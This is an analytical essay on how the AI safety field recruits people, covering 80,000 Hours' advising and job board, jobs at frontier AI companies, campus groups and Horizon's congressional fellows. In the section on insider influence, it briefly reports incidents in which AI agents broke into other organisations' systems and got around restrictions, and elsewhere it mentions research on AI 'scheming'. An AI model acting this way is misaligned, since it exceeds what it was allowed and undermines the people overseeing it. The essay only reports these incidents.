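Older recruits describe a similar mixture of causes. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who run organisations or match candidates to jobs. Five interviewees thought that public discussion of AI risk was reaching people outside the existing community, while job losses in government, nonprofits and large technology companies were leaving experienced people looking for work with a purpose. A laid-off official might find a post through the 80,000 Hours job board, even though she became interested in AI through the news and was looking for work because of a budget cut.

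Pay is harder to assess. Safety researchers at the leading AI companies can earn far more than academics or charity staff, which must attract some people. The 2020 survey was badly suited to finding them, because respondents had to say what had increased their positive impact on the world, and few people would answer "a high salary". But pay cannot be the whole explanation, because at least three of the 18 professionals had left stable, well-paid jobs to make the move.

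These explanations don't rule out a large role for career advice. ChatGPT may make someone worry about AI, and 80,000 Hours may then point them to a job. But a worried student in 2016 had few other places to go for advice, while students now have university courses, fellowships and colleagues in the field. So although 80,000 Hours helps more people today, it is more likely that any one of them would have entered the field anyway.

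### Does recruiting others multiply one's impact?

In 2026, Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, used the 2020 and 2023 surveys to argue for more recruiting. She compares spending a little time on AI safety research or policy with spending the same time persuading an equally talented friend to do such work for the rest of the friend's life. She reasons that the friend's career will usually be worth far more than the time spent persuading him, so the recruiter nearly doubles her own lifetime impact.

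Bergal acknowledges that this depends on how good the recruiter's own work would have been and how easily the recruiter can persuade equally able people. She uses the surveys as evidence on the second point. She thinks the answers show that fairly simple programmes often change people's careers, which might have seemed too chaotic to steer. In her team's experience, workshops and other events can have a sizeable effect even when they aren't exceptionally good.

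Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. She joined Coefficient Giving in 2021 and split her time between technical safety grants and capacity building, then moved to capacity building full-time because she thought it did several times as much good. She now thinks many of the people large safety organisations are hiring could start or help lead a good capacity-building organisation, and would do more good there. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was less sure how many could, but agreed that those who could should strongly consider it.

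An example with invented numbers shows when the argument works. Suppose a researcher gives up one year of her own work to recruit ten people, and each of them works on AI safety for five years at half her productivity. If none of them would have come otherwise, she has traded one year of her work for the equivalent of 25. If eight would have come anyway, she still gains five. But if the other two take jobs that would otherwise have gone to people 90 percent as good, the gain is only half a year, which is less than she gave up.

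So the argument can hold despite great uncertainty about what recruits would otherwise have done, but not if the field has no room for them. There are signs that room is limited. AI safety fellowships expect about 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, roughly twice as many as worked in the whole field in 2025. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Some positions still stay empty for months because employers want experienced people, and few people are free to supervise junior staff. Recruiting a senior manager may therefore multiply the recruiter's impact even if recruiting another new graduate doesn't. Bergal's proposal could also help if the people she wants to move would create programmes and jobs rather than more applicants.

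One reader on LessWrong objected that time was too short for about half of those starting in AI safety in the coming year, who he expected would never catch up with the research ability of AI systems. He would already put less effort into outreach to beginners. Bergal replied that people often do useful work within a year of getting involved, even some university students, though she accepted the point for high school pupils. Another reader doubted that most recruits did good through research, and thought that helping people understand the situation mattered more. The objection about time has less force against recruiting for policy or communications jobs.

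A second worry was that the same programmes train people who go on to make AI more powerful. One commenter was unsure whether earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but thought that if they did, capacity building has probably done much more harm than good so far. Bergal answered that anyone who blames those efforts for the companies must also credit them with the movement that worries about catastrophe. Without it, she thinks, the world would have gained little time and would face the danger with less understanding. Surveys of individual careers can't settle the disagreement, because the founding of one company may have more effect than hundreds of careers.

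Others asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should leave that work for AI safety. A defender of capacity building agreed that not everyone should switch, but mentioned two doctors with strong public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI. A full estimate of what career advice achieves would subtract the good that each person, including these doctors, would have done in the job they left.

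Bergal doesn't claim to have a rigorous way of comparing capacity building with direct work. She also works for the organisation that funds much of this capacity building, and several of the people she quotes in support are her colleagues. She may still be right about past programmes, since named people with traceable careers credit particular ones, and it's unlikely that all of them are mistaken. But their accounts don't show what further funding would achieve.

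### Measuring the effect

80,000 Hours could use a lottery to find out what its advising calls achieve, since it already turns away most applicants. Staff could accept the few they most want to speak to, reject those who are clearly unsuitable, and draw lots among the rest. Before the draw, each applicant would write down their career plans and agree to let researchers track their progress. Three and five years later, evaluators with no ties to 80,000 Hours or Coefficient Giving would check everyone's job using questionnaires and public profiles, without knowing who had won a call. They would compare all the winners, including those who never turned up, with all the losers.

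Suppose 10 percent of the losers and 15 percent of the winners eventually worked on AI safety. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the evaluators would need about 680 people in each group. Calls with 680 winners would equal around half of the calls that 80,000 Hours held in 2024. Detecting a difference between 10 and 12 percent would take about 3,800 people in each group, or roughly three years of calls.

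A quicker but weaker study could use old applications. If 80,000 Hours kept the applicants' scores, evaluators could compare people who just qualified for a call with people who just missed one, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. The study could start now because the earliest applicants have had years to change jobs.

Both designs measure only the effect of the calls, because applicants who don't get one can still read the website and use the job board. To test wider outreach, 80,000 Hours could advertise in randomly chosen cities and compare them with the rest. Coefficient Giving could fund new university groups first at a random half of the universities where students had asked for money. Few people at any one university go into AI safety, so that test would need many universities and several years.

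The evaluators would also have to ask employers which candidate was their second choice for each job and find out what that person did next, because a call can change who does a job without changing how many people work on AI safety.

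## Should career advisers send people to companies building frontier AI?

80,000 Hours warns that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and it also advertises jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are building advanced AI. It now lists only safety, security and policy jobs at these companies. That policy is easy to defend for a job such as protecting a model from theft, which does good even if the employer is reckless. Research jobs are harder to defend because outsiders can't easily tell safety work from work that mainly improves a product. Employees have sometimes changed what these companies do, but nobody has shown that career advice led those employees to work there.

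### The complaints

In May 2023 a critic emailed 80,000 Hours about the OpenAI and Anthropic jobs on its job board, and repeated the complaint nine months later in a forum post, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*. Some of the jobs listed under AI safety looked like lobbying or engineering support. The job board did not warn applicants about the companies' past conduct, and the critic suspected that at least half of the applicants knew little about it.

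80,000 Hours had listed some of these jobs on purpose. Benjamin Hilton wrote the first version of its main article on the subject, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). In February 2024 he said that even a non-safety job at one of these companies could be the best career step for some readers, mainly because of what they would learn and whom they would meet. According to the critic, staff removed individual listings after complaints but kept the policy.

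In July 2024 Raemon, a forum user, asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board altogether because of the company's conduct. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. According to Raemon, the team received far less than that, and OpenAI disbanded it when its leader left. OpenAI had also pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Helen Toner, a former board member, said that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had misled the board.

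Raemon thought someone with a clear plan, political skill and the judgment to tell safety research from product work might do good at OpenAI. But a public job board can't select for those qualities, and Raemon thought 80,000 Hours should stop sending OpenAI free applicants until the company had earned back some trust.

A commenter on LessWrong asked whether 80,000 Hours would advertise a job as an environmental manager at BP. Preventing oil spills is good work, but it also helps an oil company stay in business. Similarly, a safety team can make an AI company's products easier to sell, and the company can spend the revenue on more powerful models.

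### Is a listing an endorsement?

Conor, who ran the job board, agreed with much of this. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritize preventing an existential catastrophe, and about a month earlier he had limited the board's OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. He still wanted to list those jobs because he thought a bad employer could have good roles. His best example was information security, since preventing the theft of OpenAI's models would make the world safer even if the company were reckless. Raemon disagreed weakly but thought this position was reasonable.

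The two disagreed more about alignment research. Raemon read an OpenAI advert for an alignment researcher and guessed, with 60 percent confidence, that the job was capabilities work (making models more powerful) labelled as safety. Conor gave more weight to OpenAI's description of the team. He said he might stop listing a team's jobs if it published no relevant safety research for about a year, or if its stated goal became less focused on safety. Both are good tests because outsiders can check them, but under the first, a researcher could spend a year on the wrong work before Conor noticed.

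The critics also thought most users would miss his distinction between roles and employers. A person who trusts 80,000 Hours and sees OpenAI on its job board will probably assume it approves of OpenAI, whatever the FAQ says. At the top of the board, 80,000 Hours described the jobs as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems.

There is a little evidence that users misread the board. In an earlier Twitter poll with 140 votes, 55 percent said they had not known that some jobs were listed to help people build career capital, and they considered this important. Yonatan, who reported the poll, wrote in September 2023 that changes to the board had mostly resolved his complaint, but in August 2026 he wrote that he found the board misleading again. The poll did not cover whether a listing makes an employer look good, so the critics were relying on common sense for that claim. They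 were probably right, since few people read an FAQ before looking at vacancies.

Conor changed the notice on OpenAI's listings during the discussion. Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, wanted a much blunter one. His draft compared taking a job at OpenAI with joining a large tobacco company to reduce the harm it does, and advised against every role outside safety and security. He thought people use 80,000 Hours as a kind of rating agency, and that an agency has to publish bad ratings as well as good ones. Many people had trusted what effective altruists said about Bankman-Fried and had been harmed as a result.

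Another commenter proposed two lists, one for jobs at employers that 80,000 Hours is happy to support and one for jobs that may do good despite the employer. This might work better than a disclaimer, because even a hurried reader would see which list a job was on.

One of the sharpest objections to 80,000 Hours listing jobs at OpenAI was that nobody who could help with safety needs the listing. OpenAI is so famous that anyone who first learns from 80,000 Hours that they could work there probably knows too little about AI to help. Others already know about the company but are unsure whether to apply, and the listing persuades them because they trust 80,000 Hours. On this account, the listing mostly lends OpenAI a good reputation. But the objection leaves out people such as a security engineer who knows all about OpenAI and needs only to learn that a particular team is hiring this week.

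### The case for taking such a job

80,000 Hours substantially updated its article in August 2024, the month after Raemon's post. It drew on three surveys of people it considers experts, and its recommendation is "it's complicated". The tone changed slightly from the original 2023 version, which referred to "many roles" with a high potential to reduce risks, to the update, which refers to "some roles".

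The main argument in favour is access. A safety researcher at a frontier AI company can study stronger models, use more computing power and work with people who know things that outsiders don't. Someone who writes safety procedures there can talk to the engineers who will have to follow them. Some of these jobs also need rare skills and years of experience, so the company may struggle to find anyone else.

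A careful company might also improve its competitors' safety practices. In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules for releasing more capable models safely, and within a year OpenAI and Google DeepMind had created similar policies. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic influenced them. This is encouraging, but the policies are voluntary, so companies can relax them.

The other large benefit is career capital. Frontier AI companies are among the best places to learn how AI works and where it is heading, and former employees can take that knowledge to a government or a nonprofit. The benefit shrinks if there is less time to use it, and in November 2026 Rodriguez warned that the world could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months.

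### The case against

The main argument against these jobs is that most of them speed up dangerous AI development and leave everyone less time to make AI safe. 80,000 Hours accepts this for the "overwhelming majority" of roles, including marketing, fundraising and human resources as well as engineering. It tells readers to avoid these roles unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping the company succeed.

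Safety research can also speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, is widely considered an alignment technique. It made models easier to control, but it also made them more useful and arguably sped up the field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, though experts disagree about which research does.

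Speed might have some advantages. If companies delay research while the world's supply of computer chips keeps growing, progress could come later in a more sudden jump, leaving people less time to adapt. A responsible company that stays ahead might also keep more reckless ones out. One reader pointed out that staff at all three leading companies could use this sort of argument to justify racing each other, though at most one can be the unusually responsible company that ought to win.

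Another forum post, *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, takes a harder line. It argues that no company has a workable plan for aligning AI that is smarter than people, and that one more researcher is unlikely to change that. If she discovers something important, it adds, a confidentiality agreement may stop her from sharing it outside the company. The post calls the companies' work "net irresponsible". Much of this argument depends on how hard alignment is. If the problem is close to hopeless on the present schedule, an extra researcher barely helps, but if ordinary research can make steady progress, she may help a great deal.

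The job may also change the views of the person who takes it. She will spend her days with people who believe in the company, and her shares may become more valuable the longer she stays. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for other roles. It advises employees to keep friends outside the company, save money and be ready to quit. This advice is sensible, but some of the people who need it most will be the least likely to notice that their views have changed.

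Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who thinks 80,000 Hours' guidelines are badly wrong, would still accept a job doing real safety work at a company that takes it seriously. He objects to building dangerous AI to gain career capital or influence. The job board's current rules are close to his position, although the article allows more exceptions.

### Would someone else do the work anyway?

People sometimes defend taking a harmful job by saying that someone else would have taken it. 80,000 Hours gives two reasons to doubt this defense. A company probably hires someone because they would do the work better than the runner-up, and doing harmful work better causes more harm. AI companies' high salaries and fast hiring also suggest that they are short of talented people, so a good applicant may add to their staff rather than take someone else's place.

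An example with invented numbers shows how ability and care matter. Suppose the applicant can do 100 units of work and the runner-up can do 90. In a harmful job, each unit does one unit of harm, but a careful applicant avoids a fifth of that harm. In a safety job, each unit does one unit of good, but a careless runner-up lets a third of the work turn into product development.

| | Applicant | Runner-up | Effect of taking the job if the runner-up would certainly have got it | Effect if there was a 50% chance of the job staying empty |
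|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful job, runner-up less able | 100 harm | 90 harm | 10 more harm | 55 more harm |
| Harmful job, runner-up less able and less careful | 80 harm | 90 harm | 10 less harm | 35 more harm |
| Safety job, runner-up less able | 100 good | 90 good | 10 more good | 55 more good |
| Safety job, runner-up less able and less careful | 100 good | 60 good | 40 more good | 70 more good |

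The second row is the best case for taking a harmful job, since the person who would otherwise take it would do more harm. But with these numbers, taking the job reduces harm only if the chance that the company would have filled it anyway is above 89 percent (80 divided by 90). That chance may well be lower at a company short of talent. The applicant would also need enough freedom to be careful, which a junior engineer on a product team may not have.

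The safety rows look better, but they leave out the good the applicant could do elsewhere. Suppose she could do 50 units of good at a government institute that has no other candidate for the post. The company job would then be the worse choice at the 10 units in the third row, and only slightly better at the 55 in the last column. This example is realistic because government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute can't match the companies' pay, so they may find it harder to replace her.

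One expert whom 80,000 Hours surveyed gave a different defense of capabilities work. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would add only about 1/6,000 to the field's efforts. The expert thought that the skills and influence she gained would help safety more than this small acceleration would hurt it.

But a small share of a huge harm can still be large. If the whole field's capabilities work raised the chance of human extinction by one percentage point (another invented figure), it would cause 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. Divided equally among 6,000 people, that is about 13,000 deaths each. Effective altruists use the same kind of multiplication to argue for working on AI safety, so they can't ignore it here. The expert also made an exception for large actors such as companies and funders, whose choices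 affect much more than 1/6,000 of the field. A career adviser who influences hundreds of people falls somewhere between an individual and a large actor.

80,000 Hours also argues that, regardless of the numbers, someone who believes a job does harm overall has a strong common-sense moral reason not to do it herself, even if somebody else will.

### What the board lists and advises now

By late November 2026, the job board's warnings had become much stronger than the article's. 80,000 Hours' *Anthropic* page on the board listed 38 jobs, all in safety, policy or security. It warned that frontier companies were speeding towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and called this "gambling with our future". It advised readers to take a safety job at such a company only if they had a "confident case" that it would do more for safety than their other options,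 and had discussed that case with other people.

80,000 Hours' job board page *OpenAI* listed 30 jobs in March 2026. 80,000 Hours wrote there that it had concerns about OpenAI's safety record and did "not recommend almost any roles" at the company. It kept the 30 because OpenAI might create AGI within a decade, which would make safety and security work there extremely important. 80,000 Hours' *Google DeepMind* listed only three jobs in January 2026. That page linked to the article but had no warning of its own. The November warning refers to frontier companies in general, so it presumably applies to both companies.

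These warnings address much of Raemon's complaint about tone. They also come close to accepting the argument that a person needs unusual judgment and knowledge to do good in such a job. 80,000 Hours suggests that readers discuss their case with one of its advisers, but it turns away most people who apply for advising. Many readers will have to ask someone else, and a newcomer may not know anyone suitable.

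The warnings may not reach people who find the jobs elsewhere. The effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board*, which takes most of its listings from 80,000 Hours and Probably Good, has advertised a job at OpenAI researching the safety of recursive self-improvement, with the label "Direct high impact on an important cause". The label may be accurate, but the critics objected to this kind of unqualified approval in 2024.

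80,000 Hours also discloses in the article that it has a connection to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded 80,000 Hours' main funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a good reason to get a second opinion on 80,000 Hours' view of Anthropic, though an organisation trying to please the company would be unlikely to write the November warning.

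### Do insiders change what companies do?

Working at a frontier AI company makes more sense if staff can influence it. Wiblin argued in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* (November 2026) that they can, by objecting loudly or by quitting and speaking in public. He considers the record of such pressure "pretty remarkable" for the effort involved. He says that many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and that the companies fear losing staff who decide their employer is one of the bad guys.

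This argument partly supports Raemon. If companies behave better when they fear losing talent, then a well-known adviser can add to the pressure by refusing to send them people. 80,000 Hours could reply that a boycott of safety jobs would hurt the safety team without affecting the rest of the company. Which side is right probably depends on how much a company's leaders care about having a respected safety team.

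In the largest public action by staff in 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter in July asking for means to pace AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request. The letter shows that concern about speed goes well beyond a few dissidents, and it would have been hard to organise without people inside the companies. It is weaker evidence that the employees changed the companies' positions. A company can endorse a way for everyone to slow down without slowing down itself, and its leaders may already have held the letter's view.

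The companies did pause some training that summer. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI halted training of its most capable models. The pauses followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems or got around restrictions. These incidents are enough to explain the pauses without any pressure from staff. Safety and security employees presumably helped investigate the incidents and design new safeguards. This kind of influence is less visible than a protest and perhaps more common.

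Resignations have had mixed results. When safety staff left OpenAI in 2024, they drew public attention to its broken promise, and an outcry ended its restrictive exit agreements. But OpenAI still disbanded the superalignment team. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic before his shares vested and warned that AI could kill everyone. He did what 80,000 Hours recommends, at a personal sacrifice many people would not make. A resignation can warn the public, but it also leaves the company with one fewer worried employee.

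According to 80,000 Hours' *Archive* of newsletter posts, Wiblin wrote in October 2026 that OpenAI had just fired three people who were trying to stop its models from becoming impossible to monitor. If his account is right, the risk of dismissal may discourage others from speaking up.

Staff pressure can also work against oversight. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman for allegedly being dishonest. Employees threatened to leave, Altman returned, and people he could work with replaced most of the board. Staff changed a company's conduct at least as clearly then as in any case from 2026, and many people who worry about AI safety think the change made OpenAI less accountable.

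A company with many safety-minded employees can also lobby for weak rules. Wiblin reported that Anthropic had quietly circulated a draft federal bill under which a government order to stop training a model would expire after 45 days. The bill would also have stopped states from halting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This is one critic's reading of a leaked draft, but Wiblin had defended Anthropic on his podcast in April.

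80,000 Hours' own examples are modest. Its *What should you do next?* reports that current OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and won clarifications and commitments. The other two examples are people who left the company. Jade Leung, who had led its governance work, became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Their careers support the argument for career capital better than the argument for changing a company from within.

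None of this evidence identifies the people whom career advisers placed. 80,000 Hours' *About* claims that it has helped more than 1,000 people move into work on AI risk, some of them at leading companies, but doesn't give a number for each company. Nobody knows how many of them signed the July letter. 80,000 Hours could track everyone it has helped join a frontier company and publish, without names, how many were still doing safety work two years later and how many had moved to capabilities. If most people who took a particular team's "safety" jobs ended up building products, that would be a better reason to stop listing those jobs than anything in the job advert.

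## Has this route into the field made it too narrow?

AI safety researchers are a small group who check much of one another's work, and the field's early recruiters concentrated on elite universities. Newcomers now seem to come from more varied places, but nobody has measured how much the field has changed. The career advice has also hurt some of the people who followed it, because it encourages many more people to apply than employers can hire.

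### One way of thinking

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed, then a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, and several colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares both values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their method as ethnography, which means observing what members of a group do. It reports that Ahmed and colleagues found close networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and that they saw a risk of monoculture.

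Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows debates about AI on online forums. Wanting to do the most good, she decides to work on risks from AI and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. Each step is reasonable, but she got the problem, the career and her standards for judging research from one community. She may never have had to defend her reasons to an expert who doubted them.

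A study like this can show how a group reinforces its beliefs, but not whether the beliefs are false. It also can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields, because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel groups, such as AI ethics researchers, in any depth. Climate scientists also have their own jargon, and many are friends with each other. Jargon and friendships matter less than whether outsiders can correct the group's mistakes.

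Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports several signs that alignment research is insular. Many alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Forum, a writer must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment for a living isn't enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual machine learning conferences and journals. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. The first answer is the most worrying because it means they saw no use for readers they didn't know.

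This has had drawbacks. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how the parts of a model produce its answers, keep reinventing existing methods. Another group of researchers reviewed studies of "scheming", in which an AI system hides its real goals from its developers. They feared that the field would repeat the mistakes of ape language research fifty years ago, when scientists' hopes and isolation distorted their conclusions. They noted that a small group of people, who often wrote together, had produced most of the alarming papers. These critics take scheming seriously and want stronger evidence for it.

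The usual defence of bypassing peer review is speed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. A reader who replied to Transformer denied that the field was so isolated, writing that most MATS scholars publish at main conferences and that the *AI 2027* team has worked closely with the team behind "AI as normal technology", a rival view of where AI is heading. The reader also thought the criticism applied much less to AI governance. These are good points about scrutiny, but a paper can pass review at a major conference and still address a question that a funder chose. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI.

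People in the field disagree about questions such as how soon AGI will arrive and whether to work for AI companies, but they may still share assumptions that others would reject. For example, someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2035 both assume that it will arrive soon.

The career advice may add to the problem by moving people too quickly. *How avoiding drastic career changes could support EA*, a forum post by someone sympathetic to the movement, argues that newcomers should learn to apply its framework for comparing problems, and to trust their own judgment, before anyone guides them into a new field. Otherwise, the post argues, the movement's organisations will fill with people who accept its conclusions without having worked through the arguments. This is sound advice for the long run, but someone who expects AGI within five years will be reluctant to wait a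 year for recruits to make up their minds.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a remedy that takes less time. Researchers would have to publish their materials, let others verify their claims and disclose the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find faults in a system). Outsiders could then challenge the work even if its authors all knew one another, but the rules wouldn't change who decides which questions to fund.

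### Gebru's criticism

Timnit Gebru thinks the movement's influence is worse than narrow. She co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when she refused to take her name off a paper about the biases of language models. Google says she resigned, and she says Google fired her, according to Time's *Timnit Gebru*. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. Her Wired article, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, came out on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy.

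Gebru describes effective altruists as an overwhelmingly white and male group, based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley, that now drives the AI research agenda. She thinks they have started a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Rich people who invest in AI also fund research on making it safe, so she expects the research to serve their interests. Her article ends with an alternative, Te Hiku Media, which built language technology to revive the Māori language. Its data licence ensures that Māori benefit first from any data taken from them. She contrasts this with Stability AI, which took artists' work without their consent.

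The charge about the race has some support. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Politico reported that Coefficient Giving gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and that Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. People who feared advanced AI therefore helped fund two of the companies now building it. The charge that they did so for profit has less support, though good motives wouldn't make the race any less dangerous. Moskovitz told Politico that he would put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and Coefficient Giving's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares.

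Levine has also answered the complaint that the field neglects present harms such as racist algorithms. He said that these deserve a robust response but have the same underlying cause as the feared catastrophes, because in both cases AI systems fail to behave as their programmers intended. This is true of some cases, as when a lender's model might reject black applicants because of a flaw nobody wanted. But a government's AI surveillance system may work exactly as intended, and research on making AI obey its developers would not help the citizens being watched. A field that mostly studies loss of control will tend to miss harms that people cause on purpose.

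### Student groups at elite universities

The best-known account of campus recruiting is a Washington Post story from July 2023, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). In the previous year and a half, AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, including Harvard, MIT and Columbia. Coefficient Giving paid many of the student leaders. An undergraduate leader could earn up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $14,500 towards health insurance, and the group could claim up to $100,000 a year in expenses.

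Gabriel Mukobi, who founded Stanford AI Alignment in 2022, first cared about animal welfare and found the danger from AI hard to believe. He changed his mind after joining Stanford's effective altruism club and watching AI improve. His plan for the group described a "funnel" that would carry the most promising students towards careers in the field. Because some people considered the subject disreputable, he wrote that the group would "prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". His recruiting email offered free bubble tea and did not mention effective altruism. By the time of the story, 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses.

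The line about avoiding sceptical professors is stronger evidence of narrowness than the money. Stanford has many AI experts, and a student group that avoids the sceptical ones makes it harder for its members to hear the best objections. Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who taught a class on human extinction, thought writers on the online forums were also cutting out the academic world, although they revised their work in response to comments, much as in peer review. He had expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but found that some were more interested in AI destroying humanity.

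Defenders of the effort said that few others were doing the work. Levine said that existential risks had been neglected because people thought them speculative, and compared AI to pandemics before the coronavirus. Steve Luby, who taught the class with Edwards, found the arguments persuasive and said nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be concerned. Mukobi said he understood why some people found the movement cultish. Edwards still ranked climate change as the bigger threat but had come to think there should be room for AI safety. He welcomed a plan for a new postdoctoral fellow to teach alignment as "a regular Stanford class", which would bring some of the academic scrutiny he had found lacking.

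80,000 Hours also looked for students like these. In notes to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours (2019) defined "tier 1" applicants for advising as roughly the top fifth, judged by their chance of entering a priority career, their focus on social impact and how much advice could help them. Its typical example had studied a quantitative subject at one of the top 20 universities, and another was a doctor thinking of leaving medicine. It listed its lack of focus on reaching people in this tier as a problem.

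Some of this recruiting continues. In April 2026, 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* described the first general meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, another elite university, run by a student due to graduate in 2029. University groups were the most common influence in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, so which universities have a group partly determines who enters the field.

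Today's workforce could still look quite different from the early one. *Building the field of AI safety* estimates that a few dozen people worked full-time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025. It puts the growth at 3,000 percent, which would mean that at least 97 percent of the 2025 workforce arrived after 2017. The essay credits much of the growth to active recruiting, so newcomers may resemble the people who recruited them. But the 18 interviews in *New talent is coming to AI safety* suggest that more people with careers elsewhere now want to join, though that sample is too small to describe a field of a thousand. An inexpensive yearly survey of new staff, covering their previous job, university and first contact with AI safety, would answer the question.

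### Fellows in Congress

The same funder also helped place people in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people who know about AI, biotechnology and other new technologies, and pays them to work in Washington. Remco Zwetsloot, its director and co-founder, described the program in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, then talk to government offices and think tanks until both sides agree on a match. Horizon then funds a year or two of full-time work. Most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000. Recent graduates earned $70,000, which was less than the maximum for a student group leader.

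Politico reported in October 2023 that Coefficient Giving had "effectively created" Horizon and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. More than a dozen AI fellows were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to the majority leader on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had moved directly from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI.

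Several critics thought this gave one donor too much influence. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller rivals. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued that Congress might deal with AI only once before losing interest. If so, fellows who made one risk the priority could keep Congress from considering the others for years.

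Zwetsloot replied that Horizon pursues no policy goals, does not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks and does not direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said that Coefficient Giving had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. But Politico found an August 2022 document in which the funder said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The funder also wrote there that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. These statements are compatible, because a programme can accept people of any view and still attract mostly those who share its founder's concerns, since they are the most likely to hear about it and apply.

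The offices that responded said their own staff remained in charge. Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's spokesperson said his fellow had little to do with AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee then hired the fellow full-time. Rounds's office did not respond.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon said one fellow had worked on "supporting export controls", the limits on selling advanced chips to China that many effective altruists favour. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying such chips. His office did not say whether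 the fellow had helped with it. Many people who worry about China's military want the same controls, so Banks may not have needed a fellow to persuade him. The Examiner also quoted a source close to Horizon who said fellows' views varied widely and some had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments.

Horizon's independence is harder to judge. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Coefficient Giving would be one funder among several, and that Horizon would refuse money from anyone trying to buy a policy outcome. According to the Examiner, Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. That is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Horizon's policy may stop such a donor from giving orders, but its staff would still know which donor's support mattered most to Horizon.

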